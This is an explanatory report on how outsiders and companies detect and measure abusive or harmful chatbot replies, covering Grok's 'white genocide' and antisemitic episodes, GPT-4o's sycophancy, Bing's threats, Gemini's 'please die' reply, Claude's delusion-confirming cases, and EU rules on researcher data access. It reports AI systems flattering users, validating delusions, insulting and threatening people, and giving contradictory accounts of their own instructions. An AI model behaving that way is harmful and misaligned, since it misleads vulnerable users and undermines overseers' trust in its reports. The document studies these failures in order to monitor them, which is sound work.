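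In real use, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern led staff to a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. For safety work like this, Anthropic doesn't apply the minimum group size, and a few authorized employees can trace the results to individual accounts.

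The same method can group conversations by how the chatbot behaved. Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study users who treated Claude as an authority, for example by calling it "Master". Clio also surfaced conversations in which users required Claude to call *them* "Master", which the researchers' classifier had flagged by mistake.

Grouping might also have helped xAI in May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. A classifier for insults would probably have missed many of those replies, but a large group of replies about South Africa in threads about other subjects would have looked odd to anyone browsing the categories.

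Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme case, because it needs many similar conversations to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, it let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use the tool for studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's data. A group titled "hostile replies" would therefore be a good reason to investigate, but its size would be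 a poor estimate of how many replies were hostile.

### xAI's promise to monitor Grok

xAI made its main public commitment to monitoring after the "white genocide" episode. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's account on X without permission at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to respond to incidents that, in words quoted by VentureBeat, "are not caught by automated systems". This implies that xAI already had automated checks, though the statement didn't describe them.

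xAI doesn't appear to have published anything since about the team's size, its methods or what it has caught. Outsiders can only judge it by how xAI handled later incidents, and the evidence isn't encouraging.

In July 2025, less than two months after the promise, the update that led Grok to praise Hitler stayed active for about 16 hours. Nine hours in, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had already reported complaints about Grok's political slant, after xAI told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The complaints weren't about antisemitism, but they were a reason to watch Grok's replies closely that day. If the monitoring team was working by then, either it missed the antisemitic posts for hours or it couldn't get the update reversed sooner.

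The surge of sexualized images around New Year 2026 was too large for a monitoring team to overlook, yet X didn't restrict image generation until January 9. The delay probably had more to do with company decisions than with detection. In March 2026, X reportedly opened an investigation into Grok's racist posts after Sky News had analyzed them. This suggests X's own monitoring had either missed the posts or not led to any action.

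### What OpenAI has reported

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
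| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people are in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

None of these figures measures how often chatbots reply badly. A person may show signs of distress and get a helpful answer, and many of these people presumably did. OpenAI estimated that an update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines, depending on the subject, but it gave no rate before or after. A fall from 10% to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.3% are both reductions of 70%, yet the first would leave ten times as many bad replies.

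OpenAI also reported that the new model complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous model. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in everyday use.

Automated systems graded the difficult conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives when detecting distress in real conversations in order to catch enough true cases. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from different models. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so a different panel could have judged many replies differently. OpenAI didn't state which accounts or conversations it left out of the weekly estimates.

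For measuring abuse, OpenAI's rates of harassment and hate from deployment simulation are much more useful, because they describe what ChatGPT wrote.

### What Anthropic has reported

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1,499,397 randomly sampled Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, adopt values that aren't their own, or act against their values. They rated the potential for each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

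| Severe potential to distort | Typical example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments | A user relies on Claude for moral verdicts | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

The frequencies are from Anthropic's summary of the study. Most of these conversations contain no insult or threat, so the frequencies don't measure abusive outputs. But the categories overlap a little. In some conversations about values, Claude called people in users' lives or in public life "pathetic" or "monsters", which would count as demeaning a person even though the user welcomed it.

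Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval: 0.045% to 0.052%) and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people may not return to tell Claude that its advice went badly.

The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% for software development. Programming made up about 40% of the conversations, so the overall rate would fall if more programmers started using Claude, even if its relationship advice stayed the same.

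#### Excluded conversations

The study covered only consumer use of Anthropic's website and apps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Only 110,233 of the 1.5 million conversations (7.35%) went on to the full analysis, but the published rates are percentages of all 1.5 million.

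Excluding malicious users makes sense in a study of whether Claude undermines people's independence. It would be a serious omission in a study of abuse, because someone who asks for a cruel message to send to an ex-partner could be excluded before anyone counted the reply.

The screening also removed some relevant conversations by mistake. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it excluded 11.7% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it excluded the same share from the main sample, the true rates would be about 13% higher than published.

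#### Claude as the grader

Claude Opus 4.5 graded the remaining conversations. Users were talking to the same model in about 13% of the conversations, so it sometimes graded its own replies. To check its grades, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude's grades matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and were within one level of 96%.

Rating errors of one level can substantially inflate the severe count, because moderate cases are much more common. The sample contained about 1,140 conversations rated severe for distorted beliefs and about 6,100 rated moderate. If Claude wrongly rated 5% of the moderate conversations as severe, it would add about 300 to the severe count, more than a quarter of the total. Sharma and colleagues say their rates shouldn't be treated as precise.

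### Harm without a single abusive reply

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that rating replies one at a time misses the worst harm. They describe users who drift over days or weeks toward delusions or a suicidal crisis. A person can lose sleep, withdraw from friends and use a chatbot compulsively without receiving a reply that looks unsafe by itself. They want researchers to evaluate whole conversations and record when worrying signs first appear, how they build and whether the chatbot challenges them.

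Not all of their examples support the claim that individual replies look safe. In one, a man killed his mother and himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT sometimes appeared to validate his paranoid beliefs about her. A good judge should flag a reply that confirms a delusion, even without seeing the rest of the conversation. But a judge that reads one reply at a time could easily miss mild agreement that becomes harmful through repetition.

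Anthropic's data support the broader point. Sharma and colleagues found that in most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the problem grew worse as the conversation continued. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and so may miss such patterns. The study rated whole conversations but didn't follow users between conversations.

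OpenAI has tried to address both problems. In early 2026, it described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A separate model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases where the user might harm someone else.

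These are improvements on difficult test cases, and OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after. Remembering warning signs is also risky because a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors. They also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't help someone whose chatbot belittles them a little more each day.

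Automated grading can cover every conversation, but it relies only on the text. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar messages while in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They recommend asking users after a conversation how certain they feel and whether they would consider contrary evidence, and linking donated transcripts to health records with the users' consent. These methods would be slower and more expensive than automated grading, but they could show which patterns in a conversation precede harm.

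## What distinguishes a systematic failure from a run of isolated ones?

Abusive replies amount to a systematic failure if they have a shared cause that foreseeable use keeps triggering. The most convincing evidence is an experiment in which developers remove the suspected cause and the abuse stops. Outsiders can rarely run one, so they have to combine weaker evidence. Five tests help:

1. The abuse recurs when someone repeats the conditions.
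2. It appears when people use the chatbot in ordinary ways.
3. Its rate rises well above its usual level.
4. The cases involve many users and topics.
5. Developers find a shared cause, and removing it ends the abuse.

A failure can be systematic without passing all five, and any of them can mislead.

### How the tests can mislead

Repeating a prompt doesn't necessarily repeat the conditions. The company may have changed the model or the system prompt since the original exchange, the original user may have had saved memories that influenced the reply, and the service may send the second attempt to a different server. Failing to reproduce the abuse is therefore weak evidence that it was isolated. Testers should vary the wording as well as repeat it, because a successful reproduction can also mislead. If one exact sentence produces an insult every time but slight rewordings never do, the fault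 is real but hardly anyone will encounter it.

Abuse after an ordinary request suggests a fault in the chatbot, because the user did nothing to provoke it. But a screenshot can leave out the provocation, as happened when users had Grok repeat text from their profiles. What counts as an ordinary request also changes. Requests for vulgar comments about football clubs were presumably rare on X until they became a trend.

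When cases involve many users and topics, one person's habits can't explain them. Copying can create the same appearance, though, as when a thousand people paste one person's prompt. A systematic fault may also affect very few topics, like the hypothetical instruction that made a chatbot insult anyone who mentioned one small town. The clearest sign of a systematic failure is that the cases share one feature, such as the hour, the language or the version of the app, but differ in most other respects.

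The removal test can mislead because the abuse may have stopped for another reason. Bursts often end when people lose interest, and developers in a crisis tend to change several things at once. In a more reliable version, developers run the same 1,000 prompts on a test copy of the chatbot with and without the suspect instruction, then restore the instruction to see whether the abuse returns. If 40 replies are abusive with the instruction and only one is abusive without it, the instruction is almost certainly a cause, though it may not be the only one.

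### Counting against a baseline

Suppose a company checks 2,000 random replies a day and 0.1% are usually abusive, so it expects to find two. If the cases are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of finding exactly k of them:

chance of k cases = e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!

The chances for zero through eight add up to 99.976%, which leaves a 0.024% chance of nine or more. By luck alone, that would happen about once in 4,000 days, or less than once a decade. If the company finds nine, it should assume that something has changed.

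It might prefer a lower threshold, because nine is a demanding one:

| Abusive replies in the day's sample | Happens by chance about once in | Chance on a day when the true rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 20 days | 71% |
| 6 or more | 60 days | 55% |
| 7 or more | 200 days | 39% |
| 8 or more | 900 days | 26% |
| 9 or more | 4,000 days | 15% |

With a threshold of six, the company would notice a tripled rate on most days, but it would also get a false alarm every two months.

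The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If abusive replies come in threes because the sample includes several replies to the same hostile user, then nine cases come from only three users, and chance would produce them about once a month. The baseline may also be wrong. If it comes from a single week with 14 cases, the true average could be as high as 3.4 a day, and chance would then produce nine cases in a day about once every four months. A company that tracks 200 combinations of language and type of abuse, each with two expected cases a day, would see nine cases in one of them about every three weeks by chance.

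Even a real rise in abusive outputs doesn't show that the chatbot has changed, because users may be asking for more abuse. Developers can check by running a fixed set of prompts through the old and new versions. A fault that has always been there produces no rise. Users complained for years about Replika's sexual advances, though the daily rate might have been flat.

#### Reports after a story breaks

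The baseline test doesn't work on public complaints once a story is in the news. Suppose a chatbot insults 1,000 people every day, and one in 500 of them normally posts about it, making two posts a day. After a newspaper covers the insults, one in 50 posts, and the total rises to 20 even though the chatbot still insults 1,000 people a day. With two posts expected, chance would produce 20 less than once in a trillion days, so the test would mistake the change in posting for a change in the chatbot.

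Publicity also brings out old screenshots and encourages people to provoke the chatbot into abuse that wouldn't otherwise have occurred. People often decide what to count after reading the story, and they will probably choose whatever made it striking, such as a particular phrase. That phrase is bound to look unusually common on the day it became famous.

Investigators can avoid most of this by counting replies according to when the chatbot wrote them. They would compare a random sample of stored replies from just before the story broke with random samples from earlier weeks.

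### Grok's replies about South Africa

The clearest systematic failure among the documented cases occurred on May 14, 2025, when Grok repeatedly brought up South Africa, though mostly through irrelevant claims rather than insults. It mentioned "white genocide" in threads about a streaming service's name, video games and baseball, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025).

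Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking, "is this true?" Grok answered with a discussion of attacks on white farmers. A single reply is usually weak evidence, but Golbeck chose the question before seeing the answer. If Grok had been raising the subject by accident in one in 10,000 unrelated replies, the chance of her getting such an answer would have been one in 10,000. Some selection bias may remain, since reporters might not have called her if Grok had replied normally.

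*Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed’* (NBC DFW, 2025) reports that CNBC got similar replies from several accounts. At least one of CNBC's prompts asked about "white genocide" by name, so that result is less informative than Golbeck's.

The replies also made nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that somebody had deliberately programmed them. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is hard to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, but changing the system prompt could do it. xAI then confirmed that an employee had altered Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company fixed Grok the same day, and by Thursday the replies seemed to have stopped.

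Grok's own explanations were useless. Its answer to CNBC on Wednesday was that it appeared to have been instructed to discuss the subject, and it cited users' posts and news reports. Its answer on Thursday was that no one had programmed it to do so.

The altered prompt was the immediate cause, but the deeper cause was probably that one employee could change a huge number of replies without effective review. The same had been true in February, when Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Deleting that instruction did not fix the lack of effective review, which allowed completely different outputs in May.

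### Grok's antisemitic replies

The July 2025 episode was much more abusive, and its cause is less certain. xAI said an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally revived old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company identified the responsible lines through ablation (removing parts of a system and testing what changes).

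Grok had instructions to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions sometimes led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

Ablation is the right kind of experiment, but xAI published only its conclusions. Outsiders don't know how many prompts it tested or how often Grok produced antisemitic replies with and without each line. The end of the episode doesn't confirm the explanation either, because xAI paused all of Grok's replies after 16 hours, which would have stopped the abuse whatever its cause.

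The explanation also seems incomplete. Axios reported that on July 5, two days before the update, Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council noted that the behavior wasn't new and that "every damn time" had already appeared in hundreds of Grok's replies, but he also blamed instructions Musk had added a few days earlier.

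The best public count seems to be "hundreds", which is hard to interpret. People often write "every damn time" when they are merely annoyed, so a search for the phrase would find harmless uses too. A researcher would need to count only the uses that referred to Jewish surnames, then compare their rate before and after July 7.

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, and the historian Angus Johnston described a widely shared case in which nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted before Grok did. These examples contradict Musk's explanation more than xAI's, because an instruction to be blunt or engaging could affect a reply in any thread. Some threads were inflammatory without being antisemitic. In one, PolitiFact notes, Grok made remarks about Jewish surnames after a troll account had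 called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists".

The failure was very probably systematic. Several users received the same unusual phrase within a day of an update, and xAI's experiments pointed to specific instructions as the cause. The July 5 reply suggests that part of the problem predated the update, in which case removing those instructions wouldn't have fixed everything.

### ChatGPT's flattery

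In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users were soon sharing examples of its excessive flattery. The update also made the model more likely to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

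The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But an A/B test can only detect effects on what the company measures. OpenAI looked at things like thumbs-up ratings, and people often like being flattered. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no baseline for detecting an increase. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

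Restoring the old version is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. If that is right, developers might have approved every change even if they had tested each one separately.

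A fix can work without showing what caused the problem, which is another reason to be careful with the removal test. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, although it believed the problem came from training.

### Grok's gibberish

In August 2026, some people who asked Grok ordinary questions got strings of unrelated words. *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) describes one user who had asked for a PDF and another whose source links led to sites about reinforcement learning research. The affected users who spoke to TechCrunch had been using Grok Lite and first noticed the problem on August 19.

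xAI's status page showed every service as fully operational, and TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the fault, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Neither fact is strong evidence against the users. A status page typically tracks whether servers are responding, and a server that sends gibberish is still responding.

A fault in only part of the system could also explain the failed reproduction. If 2% of servers were faulty, a tester whose 50 requests each went to a random server would have about a 64% chance of seeing gibberish at least once. If all 50 went to one randomly chosen server, the chance would be only 2%. InternetUA reports that refreshing the session often solved the problem, but that some users still saw gibberish after several attempts.

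News reports disagree about whether xAI commented. The American Bazaar quotes the company as calling the gibberish "a rare temporary generation glitch". InternetUA says that Grok's account on X posted those words in reply to a complaint, and that xAI didn't respond to a request for comment. Since the chatbot writes that account's replies, the statement may itself be generated, and "rare" may not be based on any count. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) nevertheless says that xAI acknowledged the bug and that it has been resolved.

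Nobody has published a cause or a rate for the gibberish. But several people saw the same bizarre fault within the same few days, after different requests and mostly on one version of the product, so coincidence is unlikely. It was probably a systematic failure that affected a small group. Gibberish isn't abuse, but a fault that made Grok insult 2% of its users could likewise be missing from a status page and not show up in a reporter's test.

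### Bing and Gemini

In February 2023, days after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, users reported that it had insulted and threatened them, and it urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft said that 15 or more questions in one conversation could confuse the model, and it limited conversations to five turns. Such reports then became much less common. This supports Microsoft's explanation, but a five-turn limit would also reduce any other problem that takes a long conversation to develop.

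In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about aging when it told the student to please die. The student's family shared a link to the conversation, which was hosted on Google's own site, so the reply was almost certainly authentic. Google called it nonsensical and said it had acted to prevent similar replies, but didn't identify a cause. Of all these cases, this one looks most like an isolated failure. That judgment could easily be wrong, because only Google knows whether its logs contained many similar replies.

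### When users ask for abuse

Much of Grok's documented abuse came after somebody asked for it, and people disagree about whether that makes it a failure of the chatbot.

Those who blame the user say there would be no abuse without the request. They argue that the user chooses the target and knows what the result will be, while the chatbot follows instructions, much like a word processor. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted, which supports this view.

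A filter that refuses such requests can also block jokes. Bobek and colleagues classed 9.9% of prompts to Grok as humor, including requests for Grok to roast the person asking, and 0.4% as harassment. If a filter wrongly blocked 4% of the humorous prompts, that would be about as many prompts as were classed as harassment.

The opposing argument is that abusive outputs also require the chatbot to comply. If people make 2,000 abusive requests a day and the chatbot fulfills 90% of them, it produces 1,800 abusive outputs. Persuading people to make half as many requests would leave 900. Reducing compliance to 5% would leave 100, and the company could do that without changing users' behavior.

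The word processor comparison is also weak when the chatbot writes the insult itself and posts it where the target can see it. Fontana and colleagues explain that making and sharing a sexualized picture of someone used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the picture in private and distributing it. On X, a single public request to Grok could do all four.

Companies can't easily claim to be surprised by abusive requests. NPR compared Grok's July 2025 posts with those of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft took down in 2016 after users goaded it into posting abuse.

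Researchers can measure how much an abusive output depends on the user, for example by having a hundred people make the same plain request. If 90 get abusive output, it doesn't take an unusual user to produce it, and if other chatbots refuse the same request, a safeguard is clearly feasible. If only one person succeeds, after twenty rounds of pressure, that person's effort explains much more of the result. Migliarini and colleagues call Grok's safety training "shallow" because users needed no technical tricks to get around it.

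The case for calling abusive outputs a design failure is stronger when users plainly ask the chatbot to abuse other people. These requests are foreseeable, the missing safeguard is a shared cause, and the abuse recurs whenever somebody asks. The user is still to blame for asking, but that doesn't excuse the company. The case is much weaker when the request is elaborate or when users ask the chatbot to insult only them.

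In February 2026, Britain's data protection regulator opened investigations into X and xAI that cover whether they built appropriate safeguards into Grok, according to The American Bazaar. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that the companies failed to do so.

#### Heavy users

People have the same disagreement when a few users account for much of the abuse. In the Delft data, nine users were responsible for about a fifth of the sexualized images that Fontana and colleagues confirmed as NSII. This concentration seems to support blaming individuals.

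Some concentration is normal, however. Bobek and colleagues found that the most active 1% of Grok's users accounted for 8.56% of all activity, while 76.8% of users used it only once. The nine heavy users in the Delft data were also about 1% of those who obtained NSII, so their 20.3% share suggests that this abuse was more than twice as concentrated as ordinary use. The comparison is rough because the Delft collection was a much denser sample, and denser samples catch more repeat requests.

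Heavy use by individual accounts can be evidence of a missing safeguard, because once an account has made ten abusive requests, an eleventh is easy to foresee. If Grok had refused all further requests of this kind from each user after the first confirmed case, the sample would have contained 839 cases instead of 1,526, a 45% reduction, without banning anyone.

The abuse was also spread across many targets. The two people the researchers' model identified most often each appeared in 28 conversations, less than 2% of the total. About 75% of the conversations combined at least two types of edit, and many of these edits could look harmless on their own, so a filter for explicit words would miss them.

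Fontana and colleagues conclude that platforms shouldn't treat this kind of abuse as isolated user misconduct. They have good evidence that it recurred and spread, since the cases continued for five weeks and involved hundreds of users. They couldn't run a removal test, so they can't show which safeguard would have prevented the most cases.

### Rate, volume and gravity

A tiny failure rate can produce many victims if enough people use the chatbot. At the time of the GPT-4o update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The table compares a hypothetical chatbot of that size with two smaller ones, using invented failure rates.

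| Failure | Weekly users | Share affected | People affected | Effect on each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot encourages suicide | 500,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | Possibly fatal |
| Large chatbot is rude | 500,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | Unpleasant |
| Medium chatbot writes gibberish | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 | 50,000 | Has to ask again |
| Small chatbot makes threats | 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 200 | Frightening |

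The gibberish has by far the highest rate but is the least urgent. A user of the small chatbot has a one in 100 chance of receiving a threat, which is a good reason not to use it. The encouragement of suicide has a rate 10,000 times lower, but it affects more people and could kill some of them.

If a company combined all failures into one weighted score, the result would depend mostly on the weights. Suppose encouraging one person to commit suicide counts as much as 50 rude replies. The large chatbot's rudeness then scores 50,000 points and its suicide cases score 25,000. Raising the weight from 50 to 1,000 brings the suicide cases to 500,000 points, ten times the score for rudeness. Publishing the rate, the number of people and the type of harm separately is more informative.

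Audience size is also a poor measure of severity, because a threat can frighten its target even if nobody else reads it.

A company should also investigate more serious failures sooner. If its daily sample usually contains a serious failure only once in 100 days, two would appear on the same day by chance about once in 20,000 days, so the company doesn't need to wait for nine. If a chatbot encourages suicide, the company should investigate the first case.

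## Who outside the company can check its figures?

Outsiders can roughly check a figure about Grok's public replies on X, but they can check one about ChatGPT's private conversations only if OpenAI gives them data or an authority forces it to. The European Union has fined X for obstructing researchers and is investigating how X handled the risks from Grok. But none of the laws that authorities have used against Grok so far requires a company to publish how often its chatbot is abusive.

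### What a checker needs

To check a published rate of abusive replies, an outsider needs a random sample of all replies, including any that the company later deleted, and a record of which model and settings produced each one. They also need the total number of replies to convert the rate into a number of abusive replies.

| What the checker needs | Grok's public replies on X | A private chatbot's replies |
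|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Outsiders can approximate one | Only the company has it |
| Total number | Outsiders can estimate it | Only the company has it |
| Deleted replies | Outsiders have only those they saved in time | Only the company could have them |
| Model and settings | xAI promised to publish system prompts, but only it knows what produced a given reply | Only the company knows |

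Checking a published rate can take far fewer replies than measuring it precisely. Suppose a company reports that 0.01% of its chatbot's replies are abusive. An outsider who reads 10,000 random replies should find about one abusive reply. If they find five or more, the published figure is almost certainly too low, because a correct figure would produce that result in only one sample in 270. If the true rate is ten times the published one, they have a 97% chance of finding at least five. Catching a company that reported half the true rate would take about 100,000 replies.

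An outside auditor can use a sample of replies to check the company's figures only if the company can't choose the sample. The auditor could have the company finalize its list of replies, then select from it at random. With Grok, the auditor could also check whether the list includes replies that researchers had saved independently. If 30 of 1,000 saved replies were missing, the list would probably lack about 3% of all replies, and those could include a large share of the abusive ones.

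### X's duty to assess its risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable measures to reduce these risks.

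Platforms have to consider how probable and how severe each risk is, but they don't have to measure a rate. In one of its reports, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item", according to Vergnolle. Outsiders can't test that judgment against data because "low" doesn't correspond to any number. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. AI Forensics points out that X named generative AI as a significant source of risk but didn't mention its own chatbot.

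The European Commission, which enforces these duties, opened a formal investigation on January 26, 2026. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), says the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* adds that the investigation will cover whether X submitted a risk assessment before adding the features.

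The investigation was still open on December 3, 2026, when Vergnolle urged the Commission to set clear limits on which services a platform can leave out of its assessments. Such cases are slow, and the preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, announced the same day, came in proceedings the Commission had opened in April 2024. Meta can reply before a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

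A Commission decision on Grok could include new figures, since in the Meta case the Commission reported that millions of scam advertisements had been shown billions of times. It can count Grok's deleted replies only if X has kept records of them. In January 2026, the Commission ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. If that order isn't extended, X may be free to delete some of the evidence while the case is still open.

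### Researchers' access to X's data

Article 40(12) of the DSA requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaking this rule. The fine also covered deceptive blue checkmarks and an inadequate archive of advertisements, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law.

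*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of X's fine to researcher access. The Commission found that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, restricted how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned them from collecting public posts themselves.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, asked X for data in June 2025 to help it detect accounts promoting "nudify" apps. X refused, saying AlgorithmWatch hadn't shown that its research concerned systemic risks in the EU. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X rejected many other requests in exactly the same wording. Samuel reported in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* at the end of July 2026 that a public tracker of applications to X listed no researchers who had received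 direct access.

#### The July 2026 remedies

The Commission accepted X's plan for correcting these problems in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the main commitments:

- X will process applications faster and stop charging eligible researchers for data.
- X's terms will no longer prohibit those researchers from scraping public data, which means collecting it automatically from web pages.
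- An independent auditor will assess the changes, and X will have to follow any recommendations.

X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, considered the plan insufficient, largely because of its provisions for the audit. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points.

X has challenged the fine in court, and Samuel warns that a successful appeal could change the obligations researchers depend on. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has asked to intervene in the case. On the other side, the US government has announced that it will join the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

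#### What the data could leave out

Researchers who receive access may still get incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri recorded the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the companies' research APIs. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules.

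The APIs also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok supplied 32 of the 186 fields that it sends to a web browser, and the missing ones included moderation labels and signs that it had limited a post's reach.

X's commitments don't rule out similar restrictions. A follower minimum probably wouldn't exclude the Grok account, but it could exclude small accounts' requests to Grok, which researchers need to tell whether users asked for abuse. Bekavac and Palmieri also found that posts took up to four days to enter the APIs. With a delay that long, X's API would have missed many of the antisemitic replies that Grok posted in July 2025, because xAI began removing them within a day.

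Scraping is therefore an important backup. A researcher who saves Grok's replies as they appear can later check whether the API includes them. But X has promised only to remove its contractual ban on scraping, and might still block it by technical means.

Researchers can also request data that isn't public under Article 40(4). They apply to a national regulator, which vets the project and can then require the platform to provide the data. In principle, a researcher could request Grok's deleted replies or X's record of why it removed them. The request would only work if X had the data, and X can object on security or confidentiality grounds.

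### When the same model runs outside X

The DSA covers Grok on X, but in January 2026 AI Forensics pointed out that it didn't cover Grok's own website and apps, where people could make more explicit images. AI Forensics analyzed about 2,000 users' conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This finding can't be generalized to all Grok conversations, because the policy brief doesn't explain how AI Forensics selected the ones it analyzed.

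The gap can make a figure for one product misleading. Suppose X stops Grok from making 1,000 abusive images a day on its platform, but people make half of them in the Grok app instead. The count on X falls to zero, even though the model still produces 500 a day.

The EU has since closed part of the gap. Its ban on AI "nudification" tools, which digitally undress people in photographs, took effect in the first week of December 2026. The ban is part of the AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products, so it should apply to Grok's own app as well as to X. But it doesn't cover verbal threats or insults, and it doesn't give researchers data about how people use the banned tools.

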